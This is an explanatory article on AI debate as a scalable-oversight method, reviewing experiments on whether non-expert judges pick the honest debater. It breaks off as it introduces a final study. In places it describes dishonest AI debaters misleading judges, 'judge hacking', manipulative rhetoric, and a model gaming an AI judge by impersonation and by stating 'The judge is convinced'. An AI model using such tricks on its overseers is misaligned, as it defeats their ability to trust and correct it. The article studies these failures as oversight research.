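# Can non-expert judges tell which debater is right?

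## What is a non-expert judge of a debate asked to do?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems that know more or reason better than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides which answer is correct. In the original proposal, the judge is a person, and normally a non-expert. A non-expert here is someone who could not reliably answer the question without the debaters' help, even if they are skilled in other ways.

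Researchers are interested in non-expert judges because of the way developers train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this teaches the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Hiring experts as raters helps only while experts know more than the model. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman gave the example of a model that proposes candidate drug molecules for a new disease. The model might do this better than any person, but its proposals are of little use if nobody has grounds to trust them. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects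 that people will often be unable to judge efficiently whether a superhuman system has behaved well, or whether its justification for its actions is valid. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and debate is one of several proposed solutions.

### The proposal and its central assumption

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe debate as a game between two AI systems. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The judge may simply be asked to choose the system that said the most useful true thing.

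The judge can be much weaker than the debaters because the judge sees only a small part of the argument. A complete case for an answer might include every point, the replies to it and the replies to those replies. In a debate, each side attacks the claim it thinks is its opponent's weakest, and the debate follows one line of argument until it reaches a claim small enough for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur cannot tell which opening move is best but can see who won a game between two strong players, and the result is evidence about the opening.

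They also make the point in terms of complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. They replace the person with a fast algorithm H that outputs yes or no. Working alone on a question q, H can handle only problems that are quick to solve. If an AI system supplies a supporting argument x for H to check, the answer is yes when H accepts some x, written ∃x H(q, x). This covers problems whose solutions are quick to check. If an opponent can reply with y, the answer is yes only when some x survives every possible reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate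 that the judge needs to make only about 20 checks for an input of a million bits.

These results concern an algorithm that applies its rule without error and debaters that play perfectly. When the judge is a person, the proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' assumption that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible, so training debaters to win makes them honest, but otherwise the same training rewards them for lying well.

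The assumption can fail on the debaters' side. UK AISI discusses obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find with any feasible amount of computation, so the judge never sees a refutation. The assumption can also fail on the judge's side, when the honest debater gives a sound refutation but the judge does not recognise that it is sound. UK AISI lists "good human input" among the conditions debate needs to work, and Irving and Askell (2019) argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that only experiments on people can settle questions of this kind.

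In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experiments with non-expert judges usually assign the correct answer to one debater (the honest debater) and an incorrect answer to the other (the dishonest debater). The judge's accuracy is then the share of debates that the honest debater wins.

### A debate, round by round

The following debate is invented, with rules close to those of Michael and colleagues. The debaters disagree about why Mara, the engineer in a science-fiction story, cuts the ship's radio cable. Answer A is that she wants to stop the captain from calling for rescue. Answer B, which is correct, is that she wants to hide a message that has already arrived. Both debaters have read the story. The judge has not, and starts with a credence (a probability that an answer is correct) of 50% in each answer.

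In the opening round, the debaters write at the same time, without seeing each other's text. The debater for A quotes Mara: "If he signals them, we all go home in chains." The debater for B quotes the narrator: "She read the message twice, then reached for the cable." The software marks both quotations as genuine. The judge finds the motive in A more vivid and moves to 60% for A. The judge cannot see that Mara's remark comes near the end of the story, long after she has cut the cable.

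In round two, the debater for B quotes the sentence just before that remark: "With the radio dead, the flares were all the captain had left." Mara was talking about the flares. The debater for A answers that Mara had feared rescue all along and cut the cable because of that fear. This is possible, but the judge asks for a line from before the cable was cut that shows she was afraid of rescue. The judge is now 65% confident in B.

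In round three the debater for A repeats the claim and offers no such line, while the debater for B adds one more quotation: "Nobody must know that they had answered." The judge now gives B a 90% chance of being right and ends the debate.

The judge has read four sentences of the story. The debates that Michael and colleagues ran also revealed little of the story, 3.5% on average. The judge never sees a passage that neither debater quotes. If the debater for B had overlooked the line about the flares, the judge would have had two genuine quotations and no way to discover that one of them was out of context. The central assumption is that a line like this usually exists, that the honest debater finds it, and that the judge sees why it matters.

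The judge's task varies between experiments. Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues could question the debaters and chose when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round. In some of the debates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the judge only read a finished transcript and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Bowman wants judges to be free to stay at 50% confidence even when one debater has clearly argued better, if that debater's case is still incomplete. He accepts that many debates will then end undecided, as long as the confident verdicts are right.

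### What the debaters have and the judge lacks

The expertise gap is whatever the debaters have that the judge lacks. Experimenters cannot yet have people judge debates between systems that surpass humans at everything, so they have to create a smaller gap in each experiment to stand in for the larger one.

The most common way to make a judge a non-expert is to hide a text from them. Irving and colleagues suggested this in 2018, replacing debaters who think better than the judge with debaters who know more. Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters read the text, and the judge sees only their arguments and short verified quotations. Fiction suits the purpose because nobody can know the answer in advance. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and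 55%. But the gap in expertise is narrow, since the judge may reason as well as the debaters and lack only the text. The method also depends on verified quotations, because without them, Khan and colleagues note, a dishonest debater could invent another story in which the wrong answer is right.

Experimenters can also choose a subject that the judge does not know. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had members of the public judge debates on ten scientific and technological developments that few people have heard much about, such as mirror life. No single document would settle these debates for the judge. The judges also do not start out neutral, because people bring beliefs to a question about the real world that they do not bring to an unfamiliar short story.

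When the gap is in skill, the judge may have every relevant fact on the page and still be unable to follow the reasoning, as with a long proof, a computer program or a logic puzzle. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater claims the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the two argue until they narrow their disagreement to a single inference. The judge must then check that inference without understanding its terms. Irving and colleagues expected this to leave readers uneasy, and did not claim to know whether people can do it.

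Whether the judge lacks information or skill affects how much debate helps, at least for AI judges. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker language models judge debates between stronger ones. The judges were more accurate with debate than on their own when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where judges and debaters saw the same material, the advantage was small or absent. Good results with hidden texts are therefore weak evidence about how well debate works for judges who lack a skill.

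### What to compare a judge with

A judge's accuracy means little without a baseline. The obvious one is chance, which is 50% when the judge chooses between two answers.

A more informative baseline is the accuracy of judges who see the question and both answers but no arguments. This can be above chance, when wording or general knowledge gives the answer away, but it can also be below. In the main experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges chose the correct statement only 41.3% of the time before reading a debate, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

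In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent. That answer is correct half the time, and the judge can ask questions. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one expert of unknown honesty tries to win a non-expert's approval. Comparing debate with consultancy shows what the second debater contributes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is in a similar position to the consultancy judge.

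Consultancy differs from ordinary use of a model, though, because the experimenter makes the adviser wrong in half the cases. A user who believes everything a model says will be right 90% of the time if the model is, but only 50% of the time in consultancy. Kenton and colleagues think this probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat, and they also tested a version in which the consultant picks its own answer. Their AI judges found the consultant equally convincing whether it had picked the right answer or the wrong one.

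The top of the scale is the accuracy of a judge with full access, which in a hidden-text experiment means a judge who has read the text. Even this judge scores below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have a faulty answer key. Michael and colleagues put the ceiling for their questions at about 92.5%.

How impressive a debate result looks depends on what it is compared with. Human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues were right 60% of the time alone, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For readers with the full text, Khan and colleagues took a figure of 89% from the makers of QuALITY. Debate was 38 points above chance (50%), 28 above the judge alone, 10 above consultancy and only one below full access. The last comparison understates the gap, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that careful readers had all answered correctly, and they therefore regard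 89% as a lower bound. The result is also not typical, since hidden-text experiments as a group have given mixed results.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who ask whether a judge is reliable may mean whether the judge is usually right. In most experiments, this average accuracy is the first result reported.

They may instead mean that the judge is calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the answers the judge gives at 80% confidence are correct. A judge can be accurate without being calibrated. Suppose two judges each decide 100 debates and each get 85 right. The first claims 99% confidence every time, and so expects one mistake but makes 15. The second claims 95% confidence in 60 debates and gets 57 of them right, and claims 70% confidence in the other 40 and gets 28 right. Someone who acts only on the second judge's 95% verdicts will act on three wrong verdicts out of 60. The first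 judge's confidence can't be used to pick out the more reliable verdicts because it is the same for all of them.

Real judges fall somewhere between these two. In the debates of Michael and colleagues, the scoring rewarded judges for stating their true credence. Judges were right 84% of the time overall and 88% of the time when they claimed at least 95% confidence, so their most confident answers were wrong more than twice as often as they had allowed for. Calibration alone is not enough, since a judge who answers "50%" to every two-way question is perfectly calibrated but useless. Still, when supervising AI, Irving and colleagues regard an honest admission of ignorance as acceptable and a successful lie as potentially disastrous, so confident mistakes are the ones to worry about.

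The remaining meaning is resistance, which requires the judge to stay accurate against a debater who looks for the judge's weaknesses and exploits them. Suppose a judge is right in 90% of debates between ordinary debaters, and all the errors involve arguments that depend on percentages. A debater trained over thousands of rounds to win will learn to bring percentages into every debate, and the judge's accuracy will fall. Carro and colleagues call this kind of exploitation judge hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used AI judges, describes a model that argued without an opponent and learned tricks such as impersonation and stating "The judge is convinced".

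A small demonstration in the 2018 proposal shows how a judge's average accuracy can hide weaknesses that a dishonest debater exploits. The judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six visible pixels. With pixels chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole image each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. The mistakes with random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies in the debates clustered on the digits 8 and 9, because it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

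Human judges can be manipulated too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) added manipulative rhetoric to one side of AI debates about detective stories. Sometimes that side accused the real culprit, and sometimes it accused an innocent suspect. Human judges shifted towards whichever side used the rhetoric. Most experiments with human judges do not test resistance to manipulation this directly. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that there may be strong dishonest strategies their human debaters never found, in which case part of the 84% accuracy reflects the dishonest debaters' limited skill.

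## How accurate are judges who cannot read the text the debaters have read?

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers ran four experiments in which people judged arguments about stories that only the debaters had read. In the first two, reading the arguments did not make judges more accurate. In the later two, judges were right in 84% and 88% of debates, about ten percentage points more often than with a single consultant. The experiments differed in many ways, so the results are hard to interpret without knowing how each one worked.

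### The questions

All four groups of researchers took their questions from QuALITY ("Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!"), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about texts of about 5,000 words, usually science-fiction stories. The question writers read the text first. Other readers then tried the questions, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look at the text. The hard questions are the ones that most hurried readers got wrong and careful readers got right.

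For a debate between two sides, the experimenters kept the correct answer and one incorrect answer, usually one that earlier readers had found tempting.

### One argument for each answer

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, began with the simplest form of debate, in which each side makes one argument and nobody replies. They hired 14 experienced writers through Upwork, a freelancing site. Each writer read a story, argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters, and picked one to three snippets (short extracts) from the story. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents whenever a judge chose a correct answer they had defended, and 50 cents for an incorrect one, because incorrect answers are harder to defend. The writers produced 2,944 arguments about 112 stories.

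The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Unlike the judges in the later experiments, they could look at the story, but only for 90 seconds. Parrish and colleagues compared three conditions: the story alone, the story with both sides' snippets, and the story with both sides' snippets and arguments. Clicking on a snippet took the judge to its place in the story. Workers rotated through the conditions without seeing the same question twice. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether they had been right.

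Judges did best with the story and the snippets, and adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. The table groups judges' accuracy by why the researchers chose the incorrect answer. They chose some because hurried readers often picked them, some because careful readers found them the most tempting, and about half for both reasons.

| What judges had | Tempting to hurried readers | Tempting to careful readers | Tempting to both |
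|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 70.2% | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Story and snippets | 74.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Story, snippets and arguments | 71.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

Parrish and colleagues do not say whether these percentages come from the 194 main judges or a smaller pilot group, but they report the same ranking of the three conditions for the main judges. Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Accuracy was 2 to 5 points lower when judges also saw arguments, although the researchers conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect.

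Lack of time does not seem to be the reason. Judges who had arguments to read typically finished in 57 seconds, well within the limit, and changing the limit between 60, 90 and 120 seconds made little difference in pilot runs. Of the 91 judges who answered a follow-up survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them after finding them misleading. Judges who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they ignored them, but judges who read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who did not.

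Parrish and colleagues suspected that the problem was the lack of replies. The two writers worked independently, so neither pointed out the flaws in the other's argument.

### Adding counter-arguments

The same group tested that suspicion later in the year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Newly hired writers read the existing arguments, wrote a counter-argument to one argument in each pair, and could add further snippets. Judges answered once after reading the arguments and again after reading the counter-arguments. For comparison, the same judges answered other questions with the story and all the snippets but no arguments.

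This time the researchers chose judges more carefully. They hired 32 of 144 applicants on Upwork and, after a pilot, kept the 16 who had judged best. These judges had up to five minutes for each judgment, including time with the story. They answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. At first, the bonuses made abstaining the better choice for a judge who was less than 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75%.

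| Threshold for abstaining | What judges had with the story | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% | Snippets, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% | Snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% | Snippets, arguments and counter-arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Of the answers judges gave at the lower threshold, 81% were correct without arguments and 78% with them. At the higher threshold, the figure was 83% either way. None of these differences is statistically significant. Adding counter-arguments changed accuracy very little. At the lower threshold, judges were right 72.8% of the time after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. With only 16 judges, Parrish and colleagues could have missed a small benefit from the arguments, but they found no sign of one.

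Poor writing is an unlikely explanation. Members of the research team read four of the stories and rated the arguments on a ten-point scale, where ten meant that they could not think of a better one. Honest and dishonest arguments and counter-arguments all averaged above seven. 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers and 85% of those for incorrect answers clearly responded to the opposing argument, as the writers had been asked to do. The raters did notice that some questions, such as one about a story's mood, call for interpretation, so a reader can reasonably defend both answers.

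### Debates that last until the judge is satisfied

Michael and colleagues changed most of the design at once. Their judges could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, and the debaters answered each other and the judge directly until the judge ended the debate.

The nineteen participants, all employed by New York University at the time, served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, each with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were on the research team, and three of those six had also debated competitively. The last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation for six years.

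In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation. A consultant could write twice as much, so both procedures allowed the same amount of text per round. Judges saw the debaters' speeches only after both had submitted them, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay would have given them away. Each person judged only one question per story, so that knowledge of the story would not carry over from one question to another.

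One of the published debates concerns the story *The Cool War*, in which a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans. The judge had to decide whether Pashkov wanted the Cubans to be scapegoats for his own plans, which is correct, or to cause trouble for the Americans. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the opening round, the judge gave the incorrect answer a 70% chance. The honest debater then quoted passages in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car and a guard reports finding it. The judge noticed that all of this evidence came from later in the story and that the dishonest debater had not contested it, and finished 99% confident in the correct answer. In a consultancy on the same question, a human consultant argued for the incorrect answer, and the judge chose it.

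Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies. The judges were always human, but in some cases GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, replaced the human debaters or consultant.

| Who argued | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 debates) | 74% (96 consultancies) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 debates) | 80% (76 consultancies) |

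When people did the arguing, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The p-value is 0.04, so if the two procedures were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. This is fairly weak evidence about the size of the advantage, which a rough calculation from the sample sizes puts anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

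The 84% should be compared with a ceiling of about 92.5%, which Michael and colleagues estimated from the debaters' ratings. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct. They considered about 10% of the answers a toss-up and another 3% wrong or probably wrong, and the researchers counted each toss-up as half a correct answer.

Consultancy did worse mainly because dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges. They were right in 87% of the consultancies in which it argued for the incorrect answer, and in only 74% of those in which it argued for the correct one, because its lies were so clumsy that they often revealed the answer. It was also a weak debater, with 35% of what it quoted in debates repeating earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges could catch GPT-4 lying as a consultant so easily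 that a second debater had little to add. We therefore can't learn much about debate between capable systems from the lack of a difference between 78% and 80%.

The comparison between conditions was also not fully controlled. Data collection began in February 2023, but Michael and colleagues developed the consultancy condition only in June and added GPT-4 in July. By then some participants had left and others had joined. The remaining judges had more general practice, which could have favoured consultancy, but they were still learning how to question a consultant, which could have favoured debate. When the researchers adjusted for differences between judges, human debate's advantage over human consultancy was still statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.0487).

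### AI debaters and hired judges

Khan and colleagues used AI debaters throughout and ran a larger, more tightly controlled experiment. They recruited 30 people through Pareto, which supplies data labellers, trained them, and kept 21 after a test phase. The researchers selected judges by how often they agreed with the others and how well they explained their decisions, rather than by how many correct answers they gave.

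The debaters were two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. The model wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another copy, which could not see the story, picked the one it rated most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds and were limited to 900 words in total. A program marked a quotation as verified only if its words exactly matched the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The researchers told judges not to trust any quotation that wasn't marked as verified.

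Debate and consultancy each had an interactive and a static version. In the interactive versions, the judge could comment or ask questions between rounds. In static debates, the judge read a finished transcript. In static consultancies, an AI model asked the questions and a human judge then read the transcript.

The main test covered 47 questions, each about a different story, and produced 953 human judgments. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy (88% against 78%), and the difference was statistically significant for both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). Each question received about 20 judgments, so the results are more specific to these judges and these 47 stories than the total of 953 might suggest.

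The 60% accuracy of judges without any help is less directly comparable because it comes from a separate experiment, run after the main test, with 480 judgments on 24 other questions. Some of the 28-point difference between judging alone and judging a debate may therefore be due to differences in how hard the questions were.

Khan and colleagues got similar results in seven smaller experiments, which they ran in the weeks before the main test with different prompts, word limits and versions of GPT-4. Across these and the main test, accuracy in static debates ranged from 86% to 92%, and whenever they tested both procedures, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The earliest of the smaller experiments used GPT-4 without choosing among drafts, much as Michael and colleagues had. Choosing the most persuasive draft therefore can't be the only reason AI debate did better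 here than in the 2023 study. The prompts, judges, questions and rules also differed.

### Why did the later judges benefit?

| Experiment | Judges | Access to the story | Exchange | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single arguments | 194 online workers | 90 seconds | One argument per side | 68–72% | 72–74% with story and snippets |
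| Parrish and colleagues, counter-arguments | 16 selected freelancers | Up to 5 minutes | One argument and one reply per side | 72% | 75% with story and snippets |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 participants, mostly competitive debaters | Quotations only | Until the judge stopped | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 selected and trained workers | Quotations only | Three rounds | 88% | 78% with consultancy |

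The figures for counter-arguments are those for the lower abstention threshold, and they count abstentions as not correct.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the experimenters compared debate with different things. Parrish and colleagues measured how much written arguments help when the judge already has the story and quotations picked by both sides. Michael and colleagues, like Khan and colleagues, measured the effect of adding a second debater, who brings both new quotations and new arguments. If debate helps mainly by letting each side pick evidence, the judges in the Parrish experiments had most of that benefit before they read any arguments.

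Some evidence supports this explanation. Snippets alone helped the judges in the single-argument experiment. Khan and colleagues also removed parts of the debate with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was most accurate when the debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. The arguments apparently made it easier for the dishonest debater to mislead the judge. The researchers kept them anyway because people find a debate with arguments more natural to read. In the pilot for the counter-argument experiment, human judges did a similar task when they first answered without the story, using either the snippets alone or the snippets and arguments. But Parrish and colleagues used the pilot to choose judges and set the time limit, and did not publish a comparison of how accurate those answers were.

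Michael and colleagues themselves point to the difference in judges' access to the story. A judge who can search the story may learn more from skimming it than from the debaters, and so give them little attention. In the single-argument experiment, judges with only the story were already right about two-thirds of the time, which left less room for debate to improve their accuracy. This explanation is plausible, but none of the four experiments reports how accurate judges were on the same debates with and without the story. The trials with different time limits do not resolve whether access matters, because every judge in them could still consult the story.

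Verified quotations may well be necessary for debate to work on hidden texts, as the AI judge's poor results with unsupported arguments suggest. But a lack of them does not explain why the earlier experiments failed, because the snippets in both Parrish experiments were also genuine extracts. Judges in those experiments could also click on a snippet to read the surrounding text, which is a better check than the later judges had.

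Michael and colleagues argue that an open-ended debate keeps debaters honest, because an opponent may always get another chance to answer a false claim. They also thought it important that judges could ask questions. In their early trials without questions from judges, the judges stayed confused about basic points and debates often ended too soon. But in Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, and they did well in debates of fixed length. Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds only with AI judges. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy hardly changed between one round and six, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model, became less accurate after two.

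These results make it doubtful that longer or more interactive debates explain the whole improvement. It may still matter whether debaters have to defend their claims after an opponent attacks them. Debaters had to do this in the later experiments. In the counter-argument experiment, someone else wrote the replies and the exchange ended there, so the people who wrote the original arguments never had to defend them. No experiment has isolated this difference.

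Better judges might make better use of a debate, but the counter-argument experiment suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Parrish and colleagues kept the most accurate half of their recruits and still found no benefit. Careful selection might matter more, however, when judges cannot read the story.

In both Parrish experiments, judges earned more money for correct answers, and debate still did not help them. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour, regardless of accuracy, and ranked them on a leaderboard. In the counter-argument experiment, raising the threshold for abstention led judges to abstain more often but did not significantly change the accuracy of their remaining answers. Incentives therefore look like a weak explanation for the difference in results, although no one has directly compared the leaderboard with cash bonuses.

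The experiments also differed in the questions they used. Michael and colleagues left out questions that a reader could answer from one or two sentences, since a single quotation might settle them. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every careful reader had called unambiguous, and checked each one by hand. The Parrish experiments included more questions of interpretation, on which a debate is less likely to show that one answer is wrong. This difference may have contributed to the null results, but this too is untested.

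### Were the judges ordinary people?

All the judges were non-experts on the stories, but that does not make them typical members of the public.

The 194 online workers came closest, but they too were screened. Applicants needed at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate. They then took a short reading test, which 249 of 400 passed by scoring above 90%. For the counter-argument experiment, Parrish and colleagues graded applicants on two pieces of writing and preferred teachers, writers and lawyers.

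The judges in the successful experiments were less ordinary. Michael and colleagues' judges were mostly trained debaters who also took turns arguing for incorrect answers, so they knew from experience how a dishonest debater works. They learned the correct answer after each debate, and the group met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. Some had helped design the experiment. Khan and colleagues did not require such a background, but their judges went through training, selection and weeks of practice before the main test. They received no feedback on their answers after the initial training.

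Even within these groups, judges varied widely in accuracy. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they decided between them, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90% of the time, so the 84% average includes some judges who did much worse. Among the online workers, those who did well with the story alone also tended to do well with snippets and arguments, which suggests that part of the difference was lasting skill and not luck. Practice helped the workers only slightly, with accuracy rising by about four points in every condition between their first ten questions and their last ten.

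Some of the skill may also be specific to QuALITY. Michael and colleagues asked judges to choose the answer the question's author had marked correct, and told them how people had written the questions. When an answer was debatable, a judge could consider what the author probably had in mind or what mistake the author might have made. The researchers think this knowledge is essential for judging in their experiment. Someone who asks an AI system their own question has no separate author whose intentions or mistakes they could guess at.

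## How accurate are judges on real subjects they do not know?

Judges often already have beliefs about real subjects, unlike unfamiliar stories, and some of those beliefs are wrong. After an AI debate, human judges were right about 70% of the time in an experiment on COVID-19 claims and just under 60% of the time in one on little-known technologies. Debate helped in both, but much less than in the successful experiments with hidden texts.

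### Claims about COVID-19 and climate change

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) wanted judges who already had strong opinions for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They selected 68 people from 650 candidates on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Half of those selected accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19, and half were sceptical of it.

The judges had to decide whether specific claims were true or false. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, screened the collection for claims that, for example, had a believable false version and did not give the answer away in their wording. The researchers made the final selection by hand. A person's general outlook is not enough to judge claims this specific. Someone who believes firmly in masks can still misjudge the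 claim that surgical masks filter the air better than homemade cloth ones.

Each judge first gave an answer and a confidence rating. Copies of GPT-4o then acted as the debaters or the consultant, and could cite reference sources. Debates and consultancies both took about 11 minutes and had three rounds, in each of which the judge could ask questions. The researchers collected 448 of each.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
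|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised judges' accuracy by seven points and consultancy slightly lowered it, so judges were ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy (p < 0.01). Their confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate.

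The judges differed somewhat between the two conditions. Participants completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates, which implies that all 68 judged consultancies but only about 51 judged debates. Each person also judged several claims about the same disease, so something learned in one debate could have helped in the next.

Debate's lead over consultancy may be smaller on other subjects. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change and reports a lead of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate change was presumably closer to 4.

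These debates were also fairly civil. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the arguments. By both models' classifications, debaters used conflicting evidence on about two-thirds of the claims and rarely appealed to emotion. The results therefore apply to judges who face ordinary argument, and a debater that had learned to manipulate its judge might mislead it more often.

### What the second debater prevented

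Average accuracy figures don't show how often judges switched to a right answer or away from one, but both counts can be worked out from the percentages that Rahman and colleagues published. In the 448 debates, judges corrected 74 wrong answers and abandoned 43 right ones. In the 448 consultancies, they corrected 79 wrong answers and abandoned 85 right ones. Judges with a single consultant therefore corrected about as many mistakes as judges with two debaters, but abandoned about twice as many correct answers.

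The reason becomes clearer when the consultancies are split by whether the consultant was arguing for the correct answer.

| Procedure | Wrong answers that judges corrected | Right answers that judges abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 45% (74 of 165) | 15% (43 of 283) |
| Consultancy with an honest consultant | 75% (62 of 83) | 10% (14 of 135) |
| Consultancy with a dishonest consultant | 19% (17 of 90) | 51% (71 of 140) |

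An honest consultant was better than a debate at correcting judges' mistakes. In a debate, the honest side faces an opponent who gives the judge reasons to keep the wrong answer. But a dishonest consultant talked judges out of half their correct answers, and debate prevented most of that harm.

Whether debate is better than a single consultant depends on how often the consultant would be right. Judges finished with the correct answer in 84% of consultancies with an honest consultant and 37% of those with a dishonest one. If the consultant is honest with probability p, and judges respond as they did here, their expected accuracy is 0.84p + 0.37(1 − p). This reaches the 70% that judges achieved with debate when p is about 0.7. With a consultant who is right 90% of the time, judges would be right about 79% of the time.

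For everyday questions that a model usually answers correctly, a single adviser could therefore be more useful than a debate. The comparison favours debate when the adviser is wrong more often, or when nobody can tell how often it is wrong. Scalable oversight mainly concerns the second case. The calculation leaves out how a more trustworthy adviser might change people's readiness to believe it.

### Did the judges' beliefs matter?

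Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate helped judges with mainstream beliefs most, by 15.2 points compared with 4.7 for sceptics. These figures are differences between debate and consultancy, so they depend on how badly judges did with consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by seven points in both groups.

The difference came from consultancy. Dishonest consultants left mainstream judges with the wrong answer 71% of the time and sceptics 53% of the time. People who distrust official advice may be harder for a single AI adviser to mislead. But the difference could also be due to chance, because the evidence that debate's advantage depended on the judge's beliefs was weak (p = 0.13) in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants. Among sceptics alone, debate's 4.7-point lead was not statistically significant either (p = 0.2).

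Before the debates, sceptics were right 62% of the time and mainstream judges 64% of the time, so a person's general view of COVID-19 barely predicted whether they would judge a specific claim correctly. The sceptics' results are therefore not a test of whether debate can correct people who start out wrong.

Judges' confidence in their first answer is more informative. Debate corrected 61.5% of the wrong first answers that judges held with confidence below 40 out of 100, half of those held with confidence between 40 and 70, and a third of those held with confidence above 70. Consultancy corrected 42% in this most confident group. This difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that debate is especially good at changing firmly held wrong beliefs.

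Judges who were right abandoned their answer less often after a debate than after a consultancy, however confident they were. Among the least confident, 12% abandoned a correct answer after a debate and 41% after a consultancy. Among the most confident, 13% did so after a debate and 27% after a consultancy.

### Science and technology that few people know

Carro and colleagues used less familiar topics and judges who were new to the task. They recruited 507 native English speakers through Prolific and assigned them to five conditions. Each person judged only one question, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from an earlier debate.

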